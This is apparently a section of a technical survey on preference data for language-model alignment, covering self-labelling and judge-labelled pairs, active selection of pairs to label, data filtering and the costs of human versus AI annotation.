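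To test this, they took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models, and regenerated the responses with two models at a time. Training on the original data raised OLMo 2's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 percentage points, while training on the two-model datasets lowered it by an average of 0.1 points. Other models also did worse when trained on two-model data.

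Length explains only part of the failure. Qwen3 4B wrote a longer response than Qwen3 0.6B on 82% of prompts, but the 7-billion- and 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models wrote responses of about equal length and still made poor training pairs. For one pair of models, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the two models' answers to mathematics problems by formatting alone. Huang and Goyal's pairs in which Gemma always won probably failed for the same reason.

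Using more models helped somewhat. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark results and drew the two responses from different tiers, still with no judge. Gemma 2 2B's average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points and Qwen2 1.5B's from 0.6 to 1.5, while Mistral 7B did not improve. All three remained well below the gains from judged data. The models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters, so the heuristic may work better in larger projects such as Olmo 3. A team without a judge should still at least vary the models that write its pairs.

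### Unlabelled prompts for the KL penalty alone

Song and colleagues' HyPO, short for hybrid preference optimisation, uses unlabelled prompts without labelling anything. It trains on human-labelled pairs with the DPO loss and adds an explicit KL penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The responses that the policy writes to prompts during training provide an estimate of the penalty, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its strength.

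HyPO addresses the problem in the earlier example, where DPO let the policy shift a probability of 0.10 to a response that appeared in no pair. If the reference model gives that response a probability of one in a million, the response adds $0.10 \times \ln(100{,}000)$, or about 1.15, to the KL divergence, which raises HyPO's loss. Song and colleagues report that HyPO outperformed DPO. But the extra prompts only help keep the policy close to the reference model, and provide no evidence about which response to a new prompt is better.

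### What a labeller's mistakes do

Suppose a team has 2,000 human-labelled pairs and 20,000 unlabelled prompts. It generates one pair of responses per prompt and labels the pairs with a labeller that is right 75% of the time. The new data then contains 15,000 correct labels and 5,000 wrong ones, so the wrong labels outnumber the human ones.

If the mistakes are random, they mostly weaken the signal. Where people would prefer the first response 90% of the time, the labeller would pick it 70% of the time. The fitted reward gap shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85, but the order stays right. For close preferences, $n$ labels with a random error rate $e$ carry about as much information as $n(1-2e)^2$ correct ones, so the 20,000 labels are equivalent to about 5,000 correct ones.

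Confidence filtering helps only if confident labels are more often right. In the table's second row, the labeller is right on 90% of the pairs in its more confident half and 60% of those in its less confident half. In the third row, its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy.

| Labels kept | Pairs | Wrong labels | Approximate worth in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
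| More confident half, useful confidence | 10,000 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| More confident half, useless confidence | 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

When confidence scores help identify mistakes, the filter removes four fifths of them, and the smaller dataset is more useful than the full one. Filtering throws away half of the information if the scores don't help. It can also remove most of the difficult prompts, where the policy may most need to improve.

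The calculation doesn't apply to mistakes that follow a pattern, such as always favouring the longer response, because more labels only reinforce them. *DeDPO* (2026), which applies DPO to image generation, likewise describes the loss as biased when synthetic labels are used in place of missing human labels.

A standard statistical correction is to have the labeller also judge some human-labelled pairs. The team computes the loss on these pairs with the human labels and subtracts the loss with the labeller's labels. The average difference estimates the bias, and the team adds it to the loss on the new pairs. The labeller must not have trained on these human-labelled pairs, or it will look more accurate than it is. With only a few hundred of them, the correction will be noisy.

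### Whether self-labels add information

A policy that labels its own responses learns nothing new about what people want. Swamy and colleagues raised the same objection about reward models.

Self-labelling has no effect on average if the reference model stays fixed and the policy draws each label at random according to its own preference probabilities, so that a 55% preference produces the label 55% of the time. This is because those probabilities already minimise the expected DPO loss. SPA and DICE avoid this by recording every preference as a definite win and by making the current policy the new reference model. Both steps push the policy further in the direction that the labelled pairs had already set. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a weaker KL penalty, not from the new prompts.

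Kim and colleagues reply in effect that self-labels spread human preferences to prompts the labellers never saw. This is plausible, because a policy may rank two responses correctly before it can reliably write the better one, and training on its own rankings could then improve its writing. Experiments with hidden labels by He and colleagues support the first half of this argument, since pseudo-labels considerably improved a reward model's judgement.

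The direct evidence is weaker. Kim and colleagues found that SPA improved models even without initial preference data, so that improvement can't have come from spreading human preferences. In Lee and colleagues' tests on UltraFeedback, SPA beat DPO by only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. SPA competes with their own method, so they may not have tuned it as carefully, but the result suggests expecting only modest gains.

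A team with 2,000 preference pairs can test whether self-labelling helps by comparing it with two runs that need less compute. One is DPO on the 2,000 pairs alone with a lower $\beta$, which lets the policy move as far from the reference model as it does with self-labelling, but without new prompts. The other uses the same generated responses with random labels. If self-labelling beats both, its labels are probably helping.

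### Errors that grow over repeated rounds

When a policy labels its own responses, a bias in one round affects both the responses and the labels in the next. Length is the best-documented case. In Chen and colleagues' first round, the responses with the highest implicit rewards were on average 1,031 characters longer than those with the lowest. Training on such pairs makes the policy write longer responses, and the next round rewards length again. Chen and colleagues say self-rewarding training has the same problem.

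DICE counters this by subtracting 0.023 from the implicit reward for every character, so 100 extra characters lower a response's reward by 2.3. This value came from a search over possible penalties and brought the average difference in length down to −21 characters. The team applies the penalty while building the dataset, so it needs no extra training runs. It removes the average preference for length, but would also penalise a response that was longer for a good reason.

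The same feedback can reinforce factual mistakes or flattery, and there is no simple penalty for either. Lee and colleagues warn that SPA's repeated labelling may amplify errors. DICE mixes in the original human pairs, which gives the policy some correct labels in every round, but only on the old prompts.

The earlier check of pseudo-labels against a few hundred human judgements is worth repeating after each round. With 300 pairs and 75% agreement, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the check can detect a large fall but not a slow decline over two rounds. If agreement drops, or responses get longer while the win rate stays flat, the team should stop and use the new human labels for training.

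## Choosing which pairs people should label

A team with 100,000 unlabelled prompts and money for 5,000 labels can show people only a tiny fraction of the possible comparisons. Sampling 16 responses to each prompt gives 120 pairs per prompt. Labelling many of these pairs would improve the model little, because it can already predict which response people will prefer or because the two responses are almost the same. Active learning uses the current model to choose which examples to label. The natural baseline is random choice, which needs no extra computation and gives a representative sample.

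### What makes a label informative

The simplest rule is to pick the pair whose predicted preference is closest to 50%. If a reward model gives one response a 99% chance of being preferred, the expected label will hardly change the model. But a prediction of 50% can mean either that people are split or that the model hasn't learned what they prefer. A label is much more useful in the second case.

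An ensemble, a group of models trained on the same labels from different random starting values, can distinguish the two cases. Suppose all ten models in an ensemble predict a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first response in pair A. For pair B, five models predict 90% and five predict 10%. The average is 50% for both pairs, but the variance of the predictions is 0 for A and 0.16 for B. If a person then prefers the first response in B, Bayes' rule raises the combined weight of the five models that predicted 90% from 50% to 90%, whereas no label for A would change the weights.

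The comparison between two responses has to be uncertain, not just the reward of each response. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how a common approach goes wrong here. Optimistic exploration favours responses that might turn out to be very good, and some methods draw both responses in a pair from the same optimistic policy. In the paper's example, one response has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. If the first comparison leaves out the good response, the policy keeps favouring the other two because their rewards relative to the good one are unknown. Those two are then compared with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the good one.

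Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the best achievable objective for $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. If $r_{\max}/\beta$ is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. Always comparing new responses with the reference model's can also fail, because the new response may win so easily that the label adds little information. To address these problems, they compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous version. The proofs cover a simple problem with a fixed list of responses and no prompts, so they are more useful for ruling out designs than for predicting how a language model will perform.

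Methods for DPO use other signals. The table lists the main rules for choosing pairs before anyone has labelled them.

| Rule | Pairs to label | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted uncertainty | Predicted preference closest to 50% | A reward model |
| Ensemble disagreement | Predictions vary most across the ensemble | Several reward models, or one with several outputs |
| Implicit reward gap | The policy favours one response most strongly | A partly trained DPO policy |
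| Optimal experimental design | Together, the pairs cover the differences that matter most to the policy | The reference model |

### Ensemble disagreement at Google DeepMind

The largest reported saving in labels comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They started with a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and 200,000 training prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other tasks. Instead of people, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback labelled the pairs. It drew each label at random according to its Bradley-Terry probability, so the labels were noisy.

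They compared four ways of collecting labels:

- **Offline.** The starting model writes all the responses. The team then trains a reward model on the labels and a policy on its scores.
- **Periodic.** After every 400 batches of 64 labels, the team retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the labels so far. The new policy writes the next responses.
- **Online.** The reward model and the policy are both updated after every batch of 64 labels. The labelled pair is a random two of 16 responses.
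- **Information-directed exploration.** This works like the online scheme, but an ensemble chooses which two of the 16 responses to compare.

The ensemble consists of 100 heads, small networks that each turn the main network's internal state into a score. Together they add less than 5% to the reward model's parameters. Each head adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trainable one. The fixed networks differ, so the heads tend to make different predictions about a comparison until training on labels adjusts the trainable networks to compensate. A separate head supplies the reward used to train the policy.

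One round of information-directed exploration has five steps:

1. Take 64 prompts and sample 16 responses to each from the current policy.
2. For each of the 120 pairs per prompt, compute the preference probability under all 100 heads. Send the pair with the highest variance for labelling.
3. Update the reward model and the ensemble on the 64 new labels.
4. Update the policy on the same prompts, using the labelled pair and the pair with the highest and lowest reward scores.
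5. Take another 64 prompts, sample 16 responses to each and update the policy again without asking for labels. Use the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as one pair, and the second-highest and second-lowest as another.

One of their prompts asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The ensemble disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer. It disagreed most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral.", where a label would show which answer people prefer.

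The policy update also contains a small change that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. When the policy trains on response $y$ against response $y'$, the update to the log-probability of $y$ is proportional to

$$p(y \text{ preferred to } y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon,$$

where $p$ comes from the reward model and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Each pair appears in both orders. If $p$ is 0.7, the updates without the nudge have weights of +0.2 and −0.2. With an invented $\epsilon$ of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15, so the pair as a whole gets a slight push upwards.

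Without the nudge, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results. The nudge may work by keeping probability from shifting to responses outside the pair, which is also a weakness of DPO, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

### The measured gain and the projected one

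With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that the offline scheme reached with 200,000, a measured gain of more than tenfold. This compares the fourth scheme with the first, so it combines the effects of fresh responses, frequent updates, the nudge, extra unlabelled prompts and better pairs. Only the difference between the third and fourth schemes shows the effect of choosing the pairs. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier work on active exploration achieved two- to fivefold gains on a narrower range of prompts.

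The thousandfold gain in the paper's abstract is a projection. They fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of both schemes, where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Extending the curves suggests that a million actively chosen labels would match a billion offline ones. A billion is 5,000 times the size of the largest offline run. For the gain to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, the exponent $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for the offline scheme, and both curves have to keep their shape far beyond the data. (The square-root-log law described earlier assumes that nobody adapts the choice of pairs to the labels, so it can't confirm the projection for exploration.)

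Even the tenfold gain may be smaller with real labellers. The same simulator supplied the labels and judged the final policies, and its preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Human annotators get tired, misread and disagree with one another, and an ensemble may treat the resulting noise as uncertainty that more labels could reduce. The paper also omits details that another team would need to reproduce the result.

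Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than the offline scheme but was not competitive with the online scheme that used a reward model. A likely reason is that the reward model lets each label influence many more policy updates, including those on the unlabelled prompts in step 5.

### Active learning for DPO

In DPO, the policy's implicit reward can guide the choice of pairs to label. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt from the current policy and computed the absolute difference between the responses' implicit rewards. They labelled the 128 pairs with the largest differences, retrained the policy from its starting point on all the labels so far, and repeated the process.

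Labelling the pairs on which the policy is most confident is meant to catch confident mistakes, which receive the largest updates in DPO. With an implicit reward gap of 3, a pair's weight in the update is 0.95 if the policy has ranked it the wrong way round and 0.05 if the ranking is right. A near-tie has a weight of about 0.5 either way, so confident pairs have a higher average weight only when the policy is wrong about more than half of them. That may happen early in training, but it becomes less likely as the policy improves. Choosing pairs with large gaps may also help if their responses tend to really differ.

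The experiments used a GPT-2 model to continue film reviews in a positive tone and a Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, both with about 800 million parameters. GPT-4 provided the labels and judged the results. The table shows win rates averaged over nine runs, against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit.

| Labels | Reviews, random pairs | Reviews, largest gap | Reddit, random pairs | Reddit, largest gap |
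|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 67% | 68% | 51% | 52% |
| 256 | 76% | 82% | 55% | 56% |
| 384 | | | 55% | 58% |
| 512 | 84% | 87% | 56% | 60% |
| 768 | 88% | 90% | | |

The rule made no clear difference for the first 128 labels, because every implicit reward was still zero and the rule could not rank the pairs. On film reviews, its lead then peaked at 6 percentage points and shrank to 2 as random choice caught up. On Reddit posts, the lead was still growing when the experiment ended, and the policy trained on 384 labelled pairs with the largest gaps did better than the one trained on 512 pairs chosen at random.

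Muldrew and colleagues also tried favouring prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, as measured by entropy. On its own, this worked roughly as well as choosing prompts at random. Combining it with the gap rule helped on larger sets of film-review labels but not consistently on Reddit data, so they recommend using the gap rule by itself.

ActiveDPO, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2025, also selects pairs using the language model's own reward estimate. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) describes it as an online method whose reward model is derived from the current language model. Like the gap rule, it needs people to label pairs during training.

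### Choosing the whole batch in advance

Many teams send thousands of pairs to an annotation company at once and can't update the model between labels. Han and colleagues apply optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for choosing measurements before taking any.

Represent each pair by a vector $g$, the difference between the model's internal representations of its two responses. A label then gives information about the reward in the direction of $g$. If the chosen pairs all differ in length, for example, the labels show how much people care about length and nothing about accuracy. For a selection rule $D$, the average of $gg^\top$ over the chosen pairs forms a matrix $\Sigma_D$, which records how well the labels cover each direction. With $n$ labels, the DPO policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to

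$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big).$$

The matrix $I$ measures how strongly each direction affects the policy's behaviour, and $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is the inverse of $\Sigma_D$ over the directions that comparisons can reveal. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, adds up the results. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form for any method of learning from the labels, so changing the training method cannot remove the effect of badly chosen pairs.

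Suppose there are only two directions, with importance 9 and 1, and each pair tests one of them. If a share $w$ of the labels goes to the important direction, the trace is $9/w + 1/(1-w)$. An even split gives 20. The best split puts three quarters of the labels on the important direction and gives 16, so the team could reach the even split's bound with 20% fewer labels. If every label went to the important direction, the error in the other direction would never shrink.

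The ideal selection depends on the optimal policy, which is not yet known, so the practical version uses the reference model instead. The team generates several responses per prompt, extracts their representations, and solves an optimisation problem that gives each candidate pair a sampling probability. It can then draw the entire batch before collecting any labels. The approximation is worse when the optimal policy is further from the reference model.

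Han and colleagues first tested the method on simulated problems, where it beat random choice, especially with few labels. Choosing the responses that the reference model was most likely to write worked badly. They then trained GPT-2 Large on 175 labelled pairs of film-review continuations. The method gave higher reward at a given KL divergence, both when used to choose 175 of 1,000 prompts and when used to choose one of the 28 possible pairs from eight responses.

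Their largest test used Pythia 2.8B and 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, policies trained on a selected 50% or 60% of the pairs had higher win rates than policies trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs. This is weaker evidence for saving labels because the reference model had already trained on the chosen response from every pair in the pool, so the selection indirectly used labels that a real project would not have. The language-model tests also compared the method only with arbitrary choice, not with the gap rule or an ensemble.

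### Selecting from pairs that already have labels

Selecting pairs from an already labelled dataset, as with UltraMix, saves training time but not labelling. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) used a public Llama 3 model trained with DPO, and its pre-DPO version, to compute implicit rewards for every pair. They subtracted the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest result.

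The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after DPO on a Llama 3.1 8B model, and the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench's reasoning tests.

| Dataset | DPO, random 10% | DPO, selected 10% | DPO, all pairs | Reasoning, random 10% | Reasoning, selected 10% | Reasoning, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.6% | 17.9% | 17.8% | 55.9% | 55.3% | 56.2% |
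| Skywork | 19.6% | 20.6% | 18.1% | 63.4% | 61.4% | 83.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 17.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 70.6% |
| RLHFlow | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 77.2% |

For DPO, the selected pairs beat random ones by about 1 percentage point and did as well as the full dataset or better. But a random tenth of the data also came close to the full set, so most of the saving did not depend on how the team chose the pairs. In reasoning, the selected pairs did worse than random ones on three of the four datasets, and the full set did best on all four, with a 22-point lead on Skywork. A team that needs a reward model for mathematics or code should not use this rule to discard 90% of its pairs.

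The rule is consistent with that of Muldrew and colleagues, even though they looked for large gaps. Qi and colleagues already had the labels and kept the sign of the gap, so their lowest values are negative and belong to pairs on which the model prefers the rejected response. Muldrew and colleagues were looking for the same confident mistakes without knowing the labels.

Such pairs may also be labelling errors, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that dropping them was better. They split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into three equal groups by estimated influence, meaning how much a training step on a pair would lower the loss on separate validation pairs. Training on the low-influence group made the validation results worse, training on the high-influence group led to overfitting, and only the middle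 group produced steady improvement.

Computing influence for those 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours on one H100 processor with a 1-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced it with two scores that took 5 minutes to compute. One is the implicit reward gap, and the other is how much lower the pair's loss is under a copy of the model trained on the validation set. They kept pairs in the middle range of both. With Llama 3.1 8B, DPO on the 64% of pairs they kept gave a win rate of 87.1% on AlpacaEval against the supervised fine-tuned model. A random 64% gave 75.9%, all the pairs 78.4%, and the discarded pairs 61.2%.

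The useful pairs also varied by model, and the selections for two Pythia models overlapped more than those for models from different families. The two papers don't test their rules against each other, so whether to keep the lowest-gap pairs remains open. The quickest way to decide for a given dataset is to have careful annotators relabel 100 of those pairs. The pairs are hard examples worth keeping if the annotators mostly confirm the original labels, and noise if they mostly reverse them.

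### Splitting labels between people and AI judges

A related problem is choosing who labels each pair. Human labels are wasted on pairs that an AI judge would get right, so a team can let the judge label the easy pairs and send the rest to people. To do this, the team needs a quick way to tell which pairs are hard.

One option is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time. Muldrew and colleagues had two models label 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 repeated its choice more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 did so only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. If a team sent every inconsistent pair to people, they would have at least four times as many pairs to label with GPT-3.5 as the judge as with GPT-4.

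In an invented example, a judge labels 10,000 pairs and is consistent on 8,000 of them. It labels 90% of the consistent pairs and 55% of the others correctly, so it makes 1,700 mistakes. People then relabel all 2,000 inconsistent pairs and a random 500 of the consistent ones. If they make no mistakes, this corrects 950 errors with a quarter of the labels that full human annotation would need. Relabelling 2,500 random pairs instead would correct only 425 errors.

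The remaining 750 mistakes are more dangerous because consistency checks can miss them. A judge that always picks the longer answer, for example, is perfectly consistent. The 500 random checks are meant to catch such mistakes. If they show that most errors involve medical questions, say, the team can send all medical prompts to people. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest keeping people involved, since human checking improved their reward model far more than AI filtering did. As a compromise, Asghari and colleagues propose future work in which an AI explains why one response is better and a person checks the explanation.

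### What selection costs

Every selection rule uses extra computation to save labels. For 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration generates 320,000 responses to choose the pairs, compared with 40,000 if each prompt gets only two responses. In their Reddit experiment, Muldrew and colleagues generated 16 pairs for each one they labelled, and retrained the policy from its starting point after every 128 labels. They retrained this way partly to make the comparison clean, and they expect methods that continue from the previous policy to need less computation.

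Delay may be a bigger obstacle. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds. If people return each batch in an hour, day and night, the team waits 13 days for labels. If each batch takes a day, the team waits more than 10 months. A team that receives labels weekly can still update its model between deliveries, as in the periodic scheme, and use optimal design to choose the first batch. Larger batches can be repetitive, because the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs may include hundreds that test the same thing. Limiting the number of pairs per topic is a crude but easy remedy.

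An online system is also harder to build, because it has to generate responses, rank pairs, collect labels and train two models in a continuous loop, and a fault in any part affects the data the others receive. The gap rule needs only DPO and a sorting step. Optimal design needs no loop, but someone has to extract the representations and solve the optimisation problem.

Finally, the labelled pairs are no longer a representative sample, because they include more hard and unusual comparisons than users would produce. Labellers will probably agree less often on them than on typical pairs, and accuracy on them isn't a reliable measure of general accuracy. The pairs also suit the model that selected them, and Zhang and colleagues' findings suggest that a later model from another family may gain less from them. Setting aside 10% to 20% of the labels for randomly chosen pairs gives the team a fair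 test set and some protection if the selection rule works badly.

A team can test a selection rule before building the machinery to use it, with a few thousand pairs that already have labels. The team hides the labels, reveals some of them in the order the rule sets, and trains a policy on those pairs. It then trains a second policy on the same number of pairs chosen at random. If the two policies perform equally well, random choice is better for that project, because it needs no extra machinery and leaves a dataset that the next model can use.

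## What human labels cost, with a budget worked through

A human judgement on one preference pair can cost less than 20 cents or more than $10, depending on the task and who does it. The quoted price does not account for labels that a team pays for but cannot use.

### What goes into the price

The full bill covers prompts, responses, labelling time, quality control, discarded batches and training compute. Leaving compute aside, one usable pair costs roughly

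$$C = \frac{g + k\,w\,t}{(1-d)(1-s)}.$$

Here $g$ is the cost of the prompt and its two responses, $k$ is the number of people who label each pair, $w$ is the hourly cost of a labeller, including fees, and $t$ is the number of hours each label takes. $d$ is the share of work that the team discards, and $s$ is the share of the remaining pairs that end in a tie.

Labelling time is usually the largest part of the cost. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) cites an earlier figure of about three minutes per evaluation, or $0.75 at $15 an hour. Platforms also charge a fee, which came to a third of crowd workers' pay when *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used Prolific to label TikTok comments for hate speech. At that rate, a three-minute label would cost $1.00. If the team discards 20% of the labels and 26% of the rest are ties, each usable pair costs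 $1.69.

*ResponseRank* (2025) reports a 26% share of ties in MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowd workers judged each comparison. Forcing people to choose removes the ties, but the label on a true tie is then random.

Discarded labels can cost even more. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several, for $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay everyone but kept only the reliable workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Local students were cheaper per usable example, although their initial price was higher, at $68.75 per 100.

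Instructions also affect the time each label takes. In the pilot studies for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), annotators could compare about 90 pairs of code samples an hour, but only 6 an hour if they had to write down their reasons. At the hourly rates the project paid, that is about €0.16 a pair without reasons and €2.50 with them. Written reasons help a team find out why its labellers disagree, but a small sample of them will usually be enough.

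Responses cost almost nothing compared with human labels. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, generated more than 105,000 conversations, each ending in two candidate responses, for $15.56. Prompts from a product's own users are also cheap once someone has cleaned them and removed personal details, but prompts that specialists have to write can cost more than the labels.

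### Prices for people and AI judges

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known price comparison between human and AI labels, based on labelling two summaries of a Reddit post. Google's annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, and the post and summaries together averaged 304 words, so a human label cost $0.67. A GPT-4 label cost $0.06. This covered both passes, in each of which the model read 830 tokens and wrote a short explanation, with the order of the summaries reversed the second time. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI judge.

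A Chinese project, *HRLAIF* (2024), paid ¥6.3 per pair for three human labels. GPT-3.5 could label nine responses to a prompt for ¥0.32, but its labels were right on only 55.6% of mathematics problems. A multi-stage method raised accuracy to 80.0% and the price to ¥0.35, so better instructions for a judge can improve its labels for little extra money.

In his textbook chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. He puts AI feedback at less than a cent, though his example is GPT-4o, which is no longer a frontier model. Liu and colleagues estimated that each of their human labels cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Some of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay, so a team that hires all its labellers would probably spend more.

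| Source | Task | Human price | AI price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2023 | Reddit summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *Verbosity Bias*, 2023 | Evaluating responses | $0.75 | $0.05 |
| *HRLAIF*, 2024 | Open-ended requests | ¥6.3 for three labels on a pair | ¥0.32 for nine responses |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Mixed public pairs | $0.10 to $0.70 | |
| *Subjective Code Preferences*, 2026 | Code | €0.16, or €2.50 with reasons | |
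| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | Helpfulness and summaries | $1.30 | $0.010 to $0.019, with generation |
| Lambert, 2026 | Preference data in general | $1 to over $10 | Under $0.01 |

Banerjee and colleagues derived the $1.30 figure from a 2022 project. They divided its labour bill of at least $60,000 by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples, which gives $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, and took the lower end.

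Prices for experts are harder to find. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the annotation company Scale AI sets pay by project, expertise and regional living costs, so no single rate applies. In *ExpertQA* (2023), people with a formal education in a field and at least three years' work in it took an average of 13.83 minutes to assess one question and answer. At their pay of $15 an hour, each assessment cost $3.46. A specialist who charges $87 an hour would cost about $20 for the same work.

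The price of an AI label depends heavily on how much text the judge reads and writes. Almost 99% of Banerjee and colleagues' spending on AI helpfulness data went on judging, because their judge voted 32 times on every pair. On average, 91.9% of the votes agreed with the majority, so a single vote would have given the same label about 92% of the time at a thirty-second of the price. Extra votes may not improve the labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the AI judge matched human preferences 78.0% of the time with one explanation for each ordering of the two responses, and between 72.8% and 76.2% of the time when the researchers averaged its preferences over 16 explanations that varied more.

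An expensive model can cancel the price advantage. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.2 Pro would cost $0.36 per example, assuming 10,000 tokens each. Three crowd workers cost £0.41 in total, and a self-hosted model would cost at most $0.0025.

### Six weeks with a vendor

Large projects usually buy labels through a company that recruits and manages the annotators. The six weekly deliveries mentioned earlier come from Lambert's example of a small contract, worth about $500,000. The buyer and the company spend the first weeks on calibration, agreeing on what the instructions mean and how to handle difficult cases. More of the early data is discarded, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by week four or five.

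Lambert doesn't say how much of the data teams throw away. Suppose the six batches cost the same and the team discards half of the first, 30% of the second and 10% of each of the others. It then loses a fifth of the labels, worth $100,000, and each usable label costs 25% more than the agreed price.

Buyers cause some of the waste themselves. A team that can't train on each batch as it arrives can't tell the vendor what to change, and the vendor keeps delivering labels. A first-time buyer may spend the last weeks collecting comparisons of responses from a model it has little confidence in. Postponing is difficult because vendors book their annotators weeks ahead, especially for mathematics and coding. Lambert thinks buyers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that was never used to train a final model.

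According to Lambert, vendors give priority to big budgets and famous customers, and some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contract terms often forbid buyers from releasing what they make with the data, which matters to anyone planning an open model. Vendors also discount first batches to win customers, so a pilot may understate the later price.

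A budget of $100,000 is a fifth of the price of what Lambert calls a small contract, so a team with that much may do better with a crowd platform or its own annotators. Liu and colleagues used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week.

### Disagreement as a cost

A noisy label costs as much as a clean one and carries less information. If each labeller is right with probability $p$ and their mistakes are independent, two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their rate of agreement is

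$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \frac{1 + (2p-1)^2}{2}.$$

The value of a label relative to a perfectly accurate one is about $(2p-1)^2$, as in the earlier calculation for pseudo-labels. If two people each label with accuracy $p$ and make errors independently, this equals $2A - 1$, where $A$ is the rate at which they agree. A team can therefore estimate how much its labels are worth by having two people judge the same few hundred pairs.

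| Labellers | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Value of one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 72.6% | 84% | 0.45 |
| HH-RLHF, as Banerjee and colleagues cite it | 63% | 75% | 0.26 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | 80% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summaries | 60% | 72% | 0.20 |

Two of the paper's authors judged 50 comparisons per task for the last two rows, so each rate has a standard error of 6 or 7 points. The conversion is as rough as before, and some disagreement comes from real differences in taste, which more careful labelling would not remove.

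Published agreement figures can also depend on how a project filtered its labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for its Nvidia dataset. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more.) Three to five people labelled each pair, but the team kept only the three closest labels and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The 0.89 therefore applies to the filtered data, and a buyer should not expect the same agreement from annotators' first answers.

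Repeated labels make each pair more reliable, but they are usually a poor purchase for training. If one label is right 73% of the time, the majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.82.$$

Taking the majority of three labels raises the pair's value from 0.21 to 0.41, but lowers the value per label from 0.21 to 0.14. Labelling three pairs once each would have given about 50% more information. If mistakes are random and independent, a majority of three is worth less per label than a single label at every accuracy above chance.

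Part of the loss comes from the vote, which records 3–0 and 2–1 results the same way. Keeping all three labels as separate training examples avoids that loss, though they still cover one comparison instead of three. Repeat labels make more sense when producing a pair costs more than labelling it, for instance when a surgeon has to write the prompt. They also help identify annotators who misunderstand the task or click at random, whose mistakes the calculation does not cover. Giving a second label to a random 10% of pairs would reveal most of those annotators for 10% more money.

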